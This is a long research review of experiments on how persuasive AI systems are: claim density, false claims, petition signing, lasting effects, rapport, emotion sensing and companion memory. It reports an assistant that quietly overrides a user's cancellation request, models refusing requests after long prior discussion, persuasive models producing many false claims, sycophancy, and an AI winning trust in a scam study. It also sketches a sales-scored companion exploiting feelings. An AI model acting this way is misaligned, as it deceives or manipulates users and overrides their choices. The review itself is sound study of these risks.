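Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness. Once the researchers took it into account, they found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. Returns diminish as claims increase, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasiveness as going from 20 to 40. In the larger study of 19 models, claim density explained 44% of the variation between conditions.

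The data fit three explanations for why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a much less rational way to change one's mind.

The evidence that claim density itself matters is incomplete. The speed limit changed the length, the pace and the number of claims at once, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Under the limit, participants' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7. This is some evidence that information mattered more than warmth, though warmth wasn't held constant either.

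Chen and colleagues also found that instructing a model to use facts doesn't always help. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more prominent sources and numbers moved people no further, while those that urged a concrete action did move them further. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was and didn't count claims, so the two sets of findings don't flatly contradict each other. Using more facts seems to increase persuasion in general, but with exceptions.

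In the study of 19 models, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to rely on information, and in 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.5 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, which is almost seven false claims. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were wrong, or about one false claim.

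The false claims don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make things up, it persuaded people no better, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It seems more likely that a model trying to make as many claims as possible runs out of well-supported ones and starts making false ones.

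False claims persuade about as well as true ones because people can't tell them apart. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones. This is unsurprising, since nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. It means that an operator who is careless with the truth is no less persuasive. It also means that a conversation with evidence at every step can look like rational persuasion without being it, because so much of the evidence is wrong.

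### From opinions to actions

People often agree with a cause but do nothing about it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether AI could get people to act. The AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on an issue such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed it not to reveal this aim. To count as having signed, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

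A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It had less effect on other actions. People gave the organisation about 8 pence more from their bonus. When they could raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, they made an average of 2.3 more clicks, and this small effect depended on one of the eight petitions.

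Different methods worked best for changing people's opinions and for getting their signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it, adding 16.2 points. Helping them plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the methods added 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

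Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing. That alone is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other. In the second, all the methods worked about equally well for signing, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The failure of the factual approach is better evidence, since it appeared in both experiments. At the least, it isn't safe to assume that a technique for changing opinions will also change what people do.

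If a user already cares about an issue, asking when she plans to act on it seems to be one of the better ways to get her to act. The question also sounds much more like something a friend would say than dozens of facts about immigration, which would be odd coming from a companion.

In the last round of the contest with human experts, the AI and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers didn't repeat the speed limit in this round, so it isn't known whether the AI won by saying more, as it had with opinions.

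### How long the effects last

Effects on opinion outlast the conversation, but they shrink. In the study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, writing to their participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI didn't donate a detectably larger share of it.

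On these figures, one conversation might matter in the final week before an election but would hardly matter a year before it. Still, it is remarkable that a 14-minute chat had any effect after most of a year. The lasting effect also suggests that participants weren't simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, although politeness could account for some of the 11-point decline.

Changes to moral judgements may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. One chatbot then tried to shift some of these ratings, while a second discussed the other acts neutrally. Where the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks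 later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed.

The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change after the first day was small enough to be chance. The design is also a problem because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, arguing for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people answer a second time, so the shift could have happened without the chatbot. The comparison scenarios might not show this drift because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this explanation out. The study had 53 participants, most of them in their early twenties. A larger experiment would be more convincing, as would one that also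 pushed people away from the middle.

### Paid participants, single conversations and low stakes

The most common objection to all this work is that researchers paid the participants to talk. Outside a survey, most people would close a chatbot that started arguing about planning law. Many participants stayed longer than they had to, but they had already agreed to join a study. Two of Hackenburg's three teams suggest that getting people to talk at all may matter more than how persuasive the AI is.

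This is a serious problem for a campaign chatbot that has to find its own audience. It is less serious for a companion, whose users come back without being paid. But users who came for comfort might resent being lobbied, and none of these experiments tested that.

Suspicion could also protect people. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. This protects them only from a bias they know about. Merely learning that a message came from an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive.

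The evidence is also limited because it comes from single conversations, while people talk to companions hundreds of times. If one conversation moves someone 10 points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and a new conversation every month adds another 10 points, the shift would be 14 points after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third, and it would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 16.7. The real figure could be lower, since people tire of an argument and those who have already moved have less far to go. It could also be higher, since the follow-up after 5 to 10 months suggests that the last part of a shift fades slowly, and many users talk to their companions every day. Only an experiment with repeated conversations could settle this.

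Finally, the stakes were low. Signing takes a minute, and the £1 was a windfall. The smaller shift in the American election experiment is consistent with people being harder to persuade about things that matter more to them, and even that experiment measured preferences and intentions, not votes. Small acts still add up in politics, where campaigns spend a lot to obtain signatures and small donations. It is much harder to find out whether ten minutes with an AI could change a medical decision or turn someone against their family, because no ethics board would allow the experiment.

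## Whether rapport makes an AI more persuasive

The argument's second premise is that an AI that has rapport with someone is more persuasive than the unfamiliar chatbots in those experiments. This is the most disputed step, and the simple version of it looks wrong. Friendly wording and references to a person's life have added little to persuasion, and in one experiment each reduced it. Months of companionship might still make an AI more persuasive, but nobody seems to have tested this.

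### Three meanings of rapport

"Rapport" can refer to a warm tone, to tailoring or to a relationship. A warm tone includes greetings, praise and sympathy. Tailoring means fitting a message to what the AI knows about someone, such as explaining a tax change to a nurse in terms of her night shifts. A relationship is a history of conversations in which someone has confided in a companion, taken its advice and come to rely on it. A chatbot can be warm from its first message, before any relationship has formed, and an insurer's letter can be tailored without being warm.

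Rapport might persuade through liking, because people agree more readily with those they like. It might also work through trust, if people judge a claim by who makes it instead of checking it. People tend to argue back when they notice that somebody wants to change their mind, and they may be less alert to this with a friend. Someone an AI has comforted for months may also feel obliged to give something in return.

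A warm tone could make people like an AI within minutes. Trust, reduced wariness and a sense of obligation probably depend more on a history of interaction, so an experiment that adds emojis to a stranger's messages hardly tests them. These mechanisms are worth taking seriously because decades of research, cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), show that people are more easily persuaded by human sources who seem expert, likeable and trustworthy.

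### Warm words and tailored explanations

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) ran the most direct test of tone and tailoring. They asked 407 people in the UK to consider a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They answered again after talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

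Every participant heard the same counterarguments, which the researchers had written in advance. The assistant was randomly set to be warm or neutral, and to explain its points either plainly or through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, giving four combinations.

The neutral assistant that didn't tailor its explanations lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, and so did tailoring alone. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. People's decisions didn't detectably differ among the four groups. In each group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

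Warmth in this experiment meant greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. A companion offers much more than this, and some people find these touches irritating. The tailoring was also clumsy, since the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background. This tailoring added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise and personal references may have made people suspect an attempt to persuade them, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they didn't test either explanation. Participants rated even the neutral assistant above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly assistant with an effusive one.

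The finding that warmth backfires may not hold up. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting effects about a third larger than the ones the researchers reported. When a study of that size barely detects an effect, a repeat often finds a smaller one. It seems safer to conclude that this kind of warmth doesn't help persuasion much than that it hurts it.

A broader test of a bot's manner had a similar result. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people chat for three minutes with a bot that sought donations to a fictional wildlife charity. They created eight personalities by making the bot optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each participant then chose how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Donations didn't differ significantly between the eight personalities.

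People who felt closer to the bot gave more, by about €1 for each step on a seven-step scale. This correlation doesn't show that rapport increased donations. People who cared about wildlife may have both given more and felt closer to the bot that spoke for it, and everyone rated their closeness after choosing a donation. People also trusted the pessimistic bots less and thought them less competent, but those bots raised, if anything, slightly more money, which suggests that trust in the bot didn't drive the donations.

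This study can't rule out that personality matters. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive bots as submissive, so most people missed part of the intended contrast in personality.

Flattery may be an exception. Jones and colleagues found that it was the tactic most strongly associated with success in their own experiments. But the AI chose when to flatter, and it may have done so mostly in conversations that were already going well.

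In politics too, tailoring added very little in the study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Trust over repeated conversations

It is sensible to trust an adviser who has usually been right, and Jones and colleagues tested whether people use an AI's track record this way. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with an AI, while others only saw a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had given. Students were, on average, 95% sure of that answer.

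Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, the AI with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of a correct final answer, compared with 21% for the AI that had always been wrong. Among students who didn't learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. The percentages are rough because each group had only about 50 students, but two earlier experiments showed the same pattern.

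A good record can make an AI much more persuasive, but only if people can see that the record is good. Trust started high and fell when people saw mistakes, though Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow. Without feedback, the AI was no more persuasive in later conversations than in earlier ones.

Nobody tells a user the right answer about immigration or her marriage, so a companion can't easily earn or lose her trust on such subjects. But it might earn her trust by being right about a recipe or a bus timetable, and she might then extend that trust to politics. The experiments didn't test this. They also didn't create anything like a relationship, since the conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

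*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study at Google DeepMind, came closer to ordinary use. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and a third received no information about the person.

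Over five days, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice. Closeness grew about as fast with the chatbot that forgot everything overnight as with the one that remembered. This is surprising if relationships depend on memory, though five days may be too short for memory to matter.

After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions, by 0.34 and 0.39 points on the rating scale. Willingness rose by about 0.08 points per session, so these gaps were slightly larger than the gain from the next four sessions. Akbulut and colleagues think that, for the version with memory, the instructions to personalise may have been responsible. That version had nothing to remember on the first day, so knowing too much about people can't be the whole explanation.

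The rise over the week is the best evidence so far that repeated contact increases an AI's influence, but it is weak. Everyone had five sessions, so no comparison group had fewer, and the topic changed each day. About 10% of participants dropped out, perhaps including some who liked the chatbot least. Closeness and willingness to take advice rose together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. Participants also came for advice on things like a strained friendship, so the finding may not apply to views they didn't ask for, such as a companion's opinions on tax.

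There is better evidence that people are harder to persuade when they are on guard. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot that argued for a position on a policy issue. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. People who use a companion have no particular reason to expect a campaign, so they may be easier to persuade than strangers who have been warned. But the same is true of anyone who doesn't expect persuasion, including someone using a search assistant for the first time. This would support the premise that rapport makes an AI more persuasive only if the relationship lowered the companion users' guard further.

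### A week with an AI that people took for human

The most striking evidence for rapport comes from research on fraud. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or romance someone online, often over weeks or months, then press them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could build the trust these scams require.

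Each participant texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers told participants that both partners were people, but one was an AI. The relationships were platonic. At the end of the week, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI, especially emotional trust, and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

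These percentages come from very few people. Of the 32 who enrolled, 10 withdrew, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. That left 22, so about ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference, and the result would depend on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the figure would be about 18%. The evidence for a difference in overall trust is stronger, with a p-value of 0.007.

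The requests also differed, since the human partners suggested a puzzle game and the AI suggested a productivity app. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their jobs. They may have been less attentive than an AI that never got busy.

A more basic problem with using this study as evidence for rapport is that every participant had spent a week getting to know both partners before the request. The experiment compares two kinds of partner, but doesn't show how many people would have installed the app without that week of conversation. Participants also believed the AI was human. Someone who knows her companion is software may trust it less or feel she owes it less.

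The scams suggest that relationships matter when the request is large. Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation of about 300 people, 87% of whom worked on finding targets and gaining their trust. Criminals presumably wouldn't put so much labour into friendship if a stranger could get the same money by asking. However, they also drop people who seem sceptical or slow to reply, so some of the friendship's apparent effect may come from selecting people who were always likely to comply.

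### Shared history without persuasion

A long relationship could also affect what someone does without changing her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which an assistant's accumulated picture of a user overrides her current instruction without her permission. For instance, an assistant that has spent weeks helping someone argue for a decision might resist when she reverses it.

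Yang tested this with six language models. Each first spent ten rounds discussing a company's dismissal of an employee with a simulated user, who then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the conclusion they had reached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. Without the earlier discussion, none of the five models Yang could test refused the same requests.

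In a further experiment, 360 Americans worked with an assistant on a letter recommending an investment. Later in the story, they decided to withdraw their money and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies. For one group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Of the 60 people in this group, 45 sent the letter, including 11 who said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The group rated this assistant as no pushier than one that had followed the instruction.

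This result is worrying for anyone who lets an AI write or act for them, but it doesn't show that familiarity persuades. All the participants had the same history with the assistant, so Yang couldn't compare them with people who had none. The closest test compared two other groups, in which the assistant openly questioned the decision. In one, it cited the reason the participant had earlier ranked highest, and about 47% went on to send the cancellation letter. In the other, it didn't mention their shared work, and about 55% sent the letter. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

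### Listening and human persuaders

If rapport helps human persuaders, imitating it might make an AI more persuasive too. Some of the most lasting persuasion measured has come from door-to-door canvassing. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?* (2016) describes a field experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. Canvassers encouraged people to take others' perspective, and a single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. The canvassers were strangers, so lasting persuasion doesn't require a long relationship.

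Many campaigners believe that listening to people helps persuade them. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues explain in *Listen for a change?* that listening might encourage people to think harder, make them less defensive and improve their opinion of the persuader. Their field experiment tested non-judgemental listening separately from the rest of the canvasser's approach. Listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but didn't make the canvasser more persuasive.

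Experiments with AI have had similar results. Deep canvassing, which relies on listening, did poorly in the study of 19 models. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Argyle and her colleagues in which one chatbot asked reflective questions, as a therapist might, to help people persuade themselves of a new view. This was often the least effective of the four approaches they tried.

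Being liked and being persuasive therefore seem less closely linked than one would expect, probably because an AI that spends more time listening has less time to make claims. Listening may still keep someone in the conversation or bring her back the next day, but none of these experiments depended on either effect.

A canvasser who listens well for ten minutes is still a stranger. Argyle's team acknowledge that tailoring and long discussion might work better over months, and that an argument from a close friend might have a different effect. But friends can also influence each other in ways that an AI companion mostly can't. A friend may find out whether someone voted, tell other people, and be disappointed when they next meet, so even strong evidence that friends persuade each other wouldn't show that AI companions can do the same.

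### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of political persuasion by a companion that the user already knows. Jones and colleagues, writing in November 2026, knew of no study that had systematically examined how repeated interaction affects people's reliance on language models. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial randomly varied how much an AI sought a relationship, but it was about attachment and well-being. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset that follows people over time through persuasive conversations with AI, may help researchers see how opinions change from one session to the next. To isolate the effect of a relationship, they would also need to compare a familiar AI with an unfamiliar one that makes the same case.

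One way to do this is to recruit people who have used a companion for at least three months. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to talk with their own companion and half to talk with a new AI, built on the same model and with the same manner but without any shared history. Within each half, the AI would either argue for a policy or discuss something unrelated. The effect of the relationship would be:

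(own companion arguing − own companion on another topic) − (new AI arguing − new AI on another topic)

Suppose an unfamiliar AI moved people's opinions by 10 points and their own companion moved them by 13. The relationship would have added 3 points. Both AIs would have to use the same arguments in messages of similar length, because a companion that wrote more might be more persuasive just by making more claims. Researchers should measure opinions again several months later, and offer people a real petition to sign to see whether they also act.

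The trial would need about 5,600 people, or 1,400 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. This assumes that individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 20 points. A trial of that size is well within the range of earlier persuasion studies. Getting access to people's real companions would be harder and would probably require a company's cooperation.

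Because existing users chose their companions, such a trial would show the effect of a relationship only on the kind of person who forms one. A second trial could randomly assign newcomers to use either a warm companion or a formal assistant for several months before the persuasive conversation. People who dislike their companion would probably drop out first, so researchers should try to follow up everyone they assigned.

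Rapport might well make an AI less persuasive, if users resent the lobbying enough to trust their companion less than a stranger, so it would be worth recording whether they stop using it. A test limited to a single conversation could also miss the more plausible danger of a companion that mentions a subject now and then over a year. At least one group should therefore receive the persuasion in small amounts over many conversations.

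Such a trial could be ethical if participants agreed beforehand that their companion might try to change their mind, and learned afterwards when it had tried. Researchers could choose issues on which informed people disagree, and have half the AIs argue for each side, so that the trial wouldn't push public opinion in one direction. They would probably also have to exclude people in acute distress, which would be right, even though a trusted companion may have the most influence over them.

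## What reading a person's emotions adds

Part of the second premise is that an AI is more persuasive if it can tell how someone feels and adapt to it. Language models now identify emotions in text somewhat better than human strangers do, though both are often wrong. Only one small experiment seems to have varied whether an AI adapted to a person's state while trying to persuade them. Its results favour the premise, but they don't show that the AI read anyone's state correctly. An operator probably gains more influence from a companion's knowledge of someone's lasting troubles than from its reading of their mood.

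### Where the signals come from

Affect sensing means inferring a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or past behaviour. Chatbots rely mostly on words. A model can give a message labels such as "disappointed", or score the feeling on three scales: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how worked up the person is) and dominance (how much in control they feel). Ordinary chatbots often do neither explicitly. They have learned from human conversation to reply differently to sad and cheerful messages, so there may be no separate emotion detector to switch off.

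A voice adds pitch, pace and pauses to the words. Fast, high-pitched speech may mean excitement or fear, and slow speech with long pauses may mean sadness or tiredness. But many voice assistants first turn speech into text, which removes the tone and can introduce mistakes before the words reach the language model. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes methods for correcting such mistakes before a model judges the emotion. Models that take in sound directly can also use the tone.

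Software tracks how a person's brows, eyelids and mouth move and matches the pattern to an emotion. Watches and headsets can add heart rate and pupil size.

Past chats help to interpret all the other signals. "I'm fine" means little from someone who always writes two words, but it may be a bad sign from someone who usually writes three paragraphs. Past chats may also contain the reason for the feeling.

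### The same loop for comfort and for a sale

An emotionally attuned system estimates a person's emotional state, chooses a reply, observes the response and updates its record of them. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a companion called PAIR that does all of this. Nineteen people used it over 14 days, for a total of 1,093 sessions. When someone described an event, PAIR estimated valence, arousal and dominance. It then chose a strategy based on how intense the feeling was, how much the person could control the situation, and when the event happened. Afterwards it stored the person's corrections and how well the guidance had worked, for use in later sessions.

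Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she has burnt her sister's birthday cake. The companion estimates that she is disappointed and a little stressed. It sympathises, then suggests cutting off the burnt edge and covering the rest with cream. She laughs and says she'll try it, so the companion notes that practical fixes cheer her up.

If the company instead scores the companion on sales for a bakery, the companion makes the same estimate of her feelings and offers the same sympathy, but it suggests a cake that can arrive by six. If she hesitates, then buys after hearing that her sister won't mind, the companion records that reassurance led to a sale. She may well be glad she bought the cake. The two versions sense her feelings in the same way and differ only in which replies score highly, so nobody could tell from the sensing alone which one she was using.

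### How accurate the readings are

Researchers usually check a model's reading of an emotion against other people's judgement, which may also be wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, instead collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans and asked them to mark which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or "neutral". Five language models and human readers then labelled the same posts.

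The researchers scored the models and human readers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the emotions a reader named that were right) with recall (the share of the writer's emotions that the reader found). A perfect score is 1. The models averaged 0.40, human readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28. The models were no more precise than the similar readers, but they found about half of the emotions that writers reported, while the similar readers found 29%.

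A score of 0.40 is low, though the task was hard. If a model chose "annoyance" when the writer chose "anger", that counted as a mistake, and some writers were labelling posts that were months old. The models date from 2024 and saw single posts without the history a companion has.

Models do much better on emotional intelligence tests, which typically ask what someone in a described situation would feel or should do. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro in which leading models outperformed people on five such tests. But knowing how people generally feel after losing a job is different from knowing how one person feels about losing hers. Models also do worse with images. *Seeing is Not Understanding* (2025) tested nine models on pictures and text from Reddit, and even the best, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had trouble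 with complex emotions such as sarcasm. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, a 2025 survey, reports that models working with several kinds of input still lagged behind people.

Newer models have probably improved on all these results, but the text itself may limit how accurately a model can read emotions. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, points out that people express their emotions only weakly in what they write, and it relies on users' own reports instead of automatic classifiers. In the PAIR study, the estimates matched people's own reports better for valence and dominance than for arousal.

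Quan and colleagues also found that how well people felt understood had little to do with how accurate the estimates were. People felt understood when PAIR asked about their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings. An AI can therefore gain some of the benefits of empathy without reading people's emotions very accurately.

### Expressions and emotions

Some psychologists doubt that anyone can read emotions from outward signs alone. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial movements. They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl when concentrating or confused. Expressions also vary between cultures and situations. Software that reliably detects scowls can therefore still be wrong when it reports anger.

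This is a strong objection to a camera that labels the faces of passers-by. It applies less to a companion whose user has just written that her landlord kept her deposit, because her words and the situation rule out most other explanations for her scowl. Barrett and her colleagues themselves stressed how much context matters. The objection still partly applies, since people can also hide their feelings in what they write, and a racing heart could come from anger, excitement or coffee.

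The objection is less reassuring about manipulation than it looks, though. A system scored on sales needs only a signal that predicts how a user will respond to a reply, and that signal needn't correspond to any one emotion. If people who pause before answering tend to buy after a second offer, the system can learn to make a second offer after a pause, whether the pause means doubt, boredom or a distraction.

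### Whether a correct reading persuades

Reading someone's mood helps a persuader only if the best reply depends on the mood. Suppose half of an AI's listeners are calm and half are anxious. Plain facts move the calm ones 12 points and the anxious ones 8, while starting with reassurance moves them 9 and 10. An AI that can't tell them apart does best by giving everyone facts, which moves them 10 points on average. One that always reads them correctly averages 11, and one that is right 70% of the time averages 10.25. In this invented example, perfect reading increases the average effect by only 10%, and 70% accuracy increases it by only 2.5%. The gains would be much larger if the wrong reply drove anxious people away.

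*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of 6 to 8 minutes with a chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning this. In the other two, it received neither. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the study.

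Before they knew about the sensing, people rated the emotion-sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side. People moved towards that side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

On a 100-point scale, the extra shift would be nearly 10 points, about as much as a whole conversation often produced in the large persuasion experiments. An effect that big from reading heart rate and pupil size would be very surprising. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, so the true effect could be small.

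The experiment also doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone correctly. The measurements and the instruction to adapt always came together, and they changed the chatbot's style. With sensing on, about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. Perhaps people found it more persuasive because it made more statements and asked fewer questions. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, accurate sensing would have added nothing.

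After people learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points. Its effect on opinions did not clearly shrink. The informed half of the session always came second, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. One participant said they knew about the sensing but couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

### Agreeableness in spoken conversation

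People can misjudge whether they have been persuaded. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, reported an experiment in which 616 British adults either talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes or only recorded their own views. The subject was whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the AI to hold one position, to hold the other, or to discuss the question without being assigned a position.

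People who talked to the AI assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved about 10 points towards that view on a 100-point scale, compared with people who only recorded their opinions. The AI assigned the opposite view moved people about 4 points. The AI with no assigned view also moved people about 4 points, towards "not far enough", so an AI can shift opinions without anyone telling it which way to argue.

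Another model then classified whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic in each conversation, for instance by praising the user heavily or dropping a challenge when the user resisted. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change. However, users in sycophantic conversations tended to feel more aligned with the AI, feel better afterwards and rate the conversation as more persuasive. Agreeable behaviour seems to affect people's enjoyment of a conversation more than their opinions, much as friendliness did in the experiments on rapport.

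This finding is tentative because the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random, and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The analysis also seems to measure movement along the scale rather than towards the AI's side. If sycophancy helped the AI argue for both positions, the effects could partly cancel out.

The study doesn't test whether an AI gains anything from hearing emotion in a voice, because GPT-4o received only transcripts made by a separate program. So there is still no direct evidence that reading emotion from a person's voice or face makes an AI more persuasive.

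### Passing moods and lasting vulnerabilities

The upset from a bad meeting soon passes, but grief, debt and loneliness can last for months or years and leave someone open to particular kinds of influence throughout. A user may tell a companion about these directly, so it doesn't have to infer them.

Memory features then store such facts, often without the user asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a request from the user, and 52% contained psychological insights about the person. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 entries from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and found that 95% had been created without a request.

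Some of those entries recorded temporary problems as lasting facts about the user. A question about a cough became a record that the user has a persistent cough, and another entry recorded that a user's electricity had been disconnected. The riskiest health details made up 3.6% of both chats and memories, so Zaman and Hoque's own figures don't support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps such details. The greater danger is that one short entry can bring a hardship into every later conversation, perhaps after the hardship has ended.

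Systems can also infer things users never state, with mixed success. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed the messages in which 1,057 ChatGPT users described themselves, then asked a model to guess their country, gender and age group. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. But it relied heavily on stereotypes, mistaking half of the women for men and getting the age group wrong for everyone aged 45 or over.

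Personality is harder to infer than emotion. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained classifiers on chats from 668 users to sort people into three levels of each trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached 61% at best and improved with longer histories. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used recorded conversations instead and found a correlation of at most 0.27 between models' estimates and measured traits, so the estimates accounted for at most about 7% of the variation between people.

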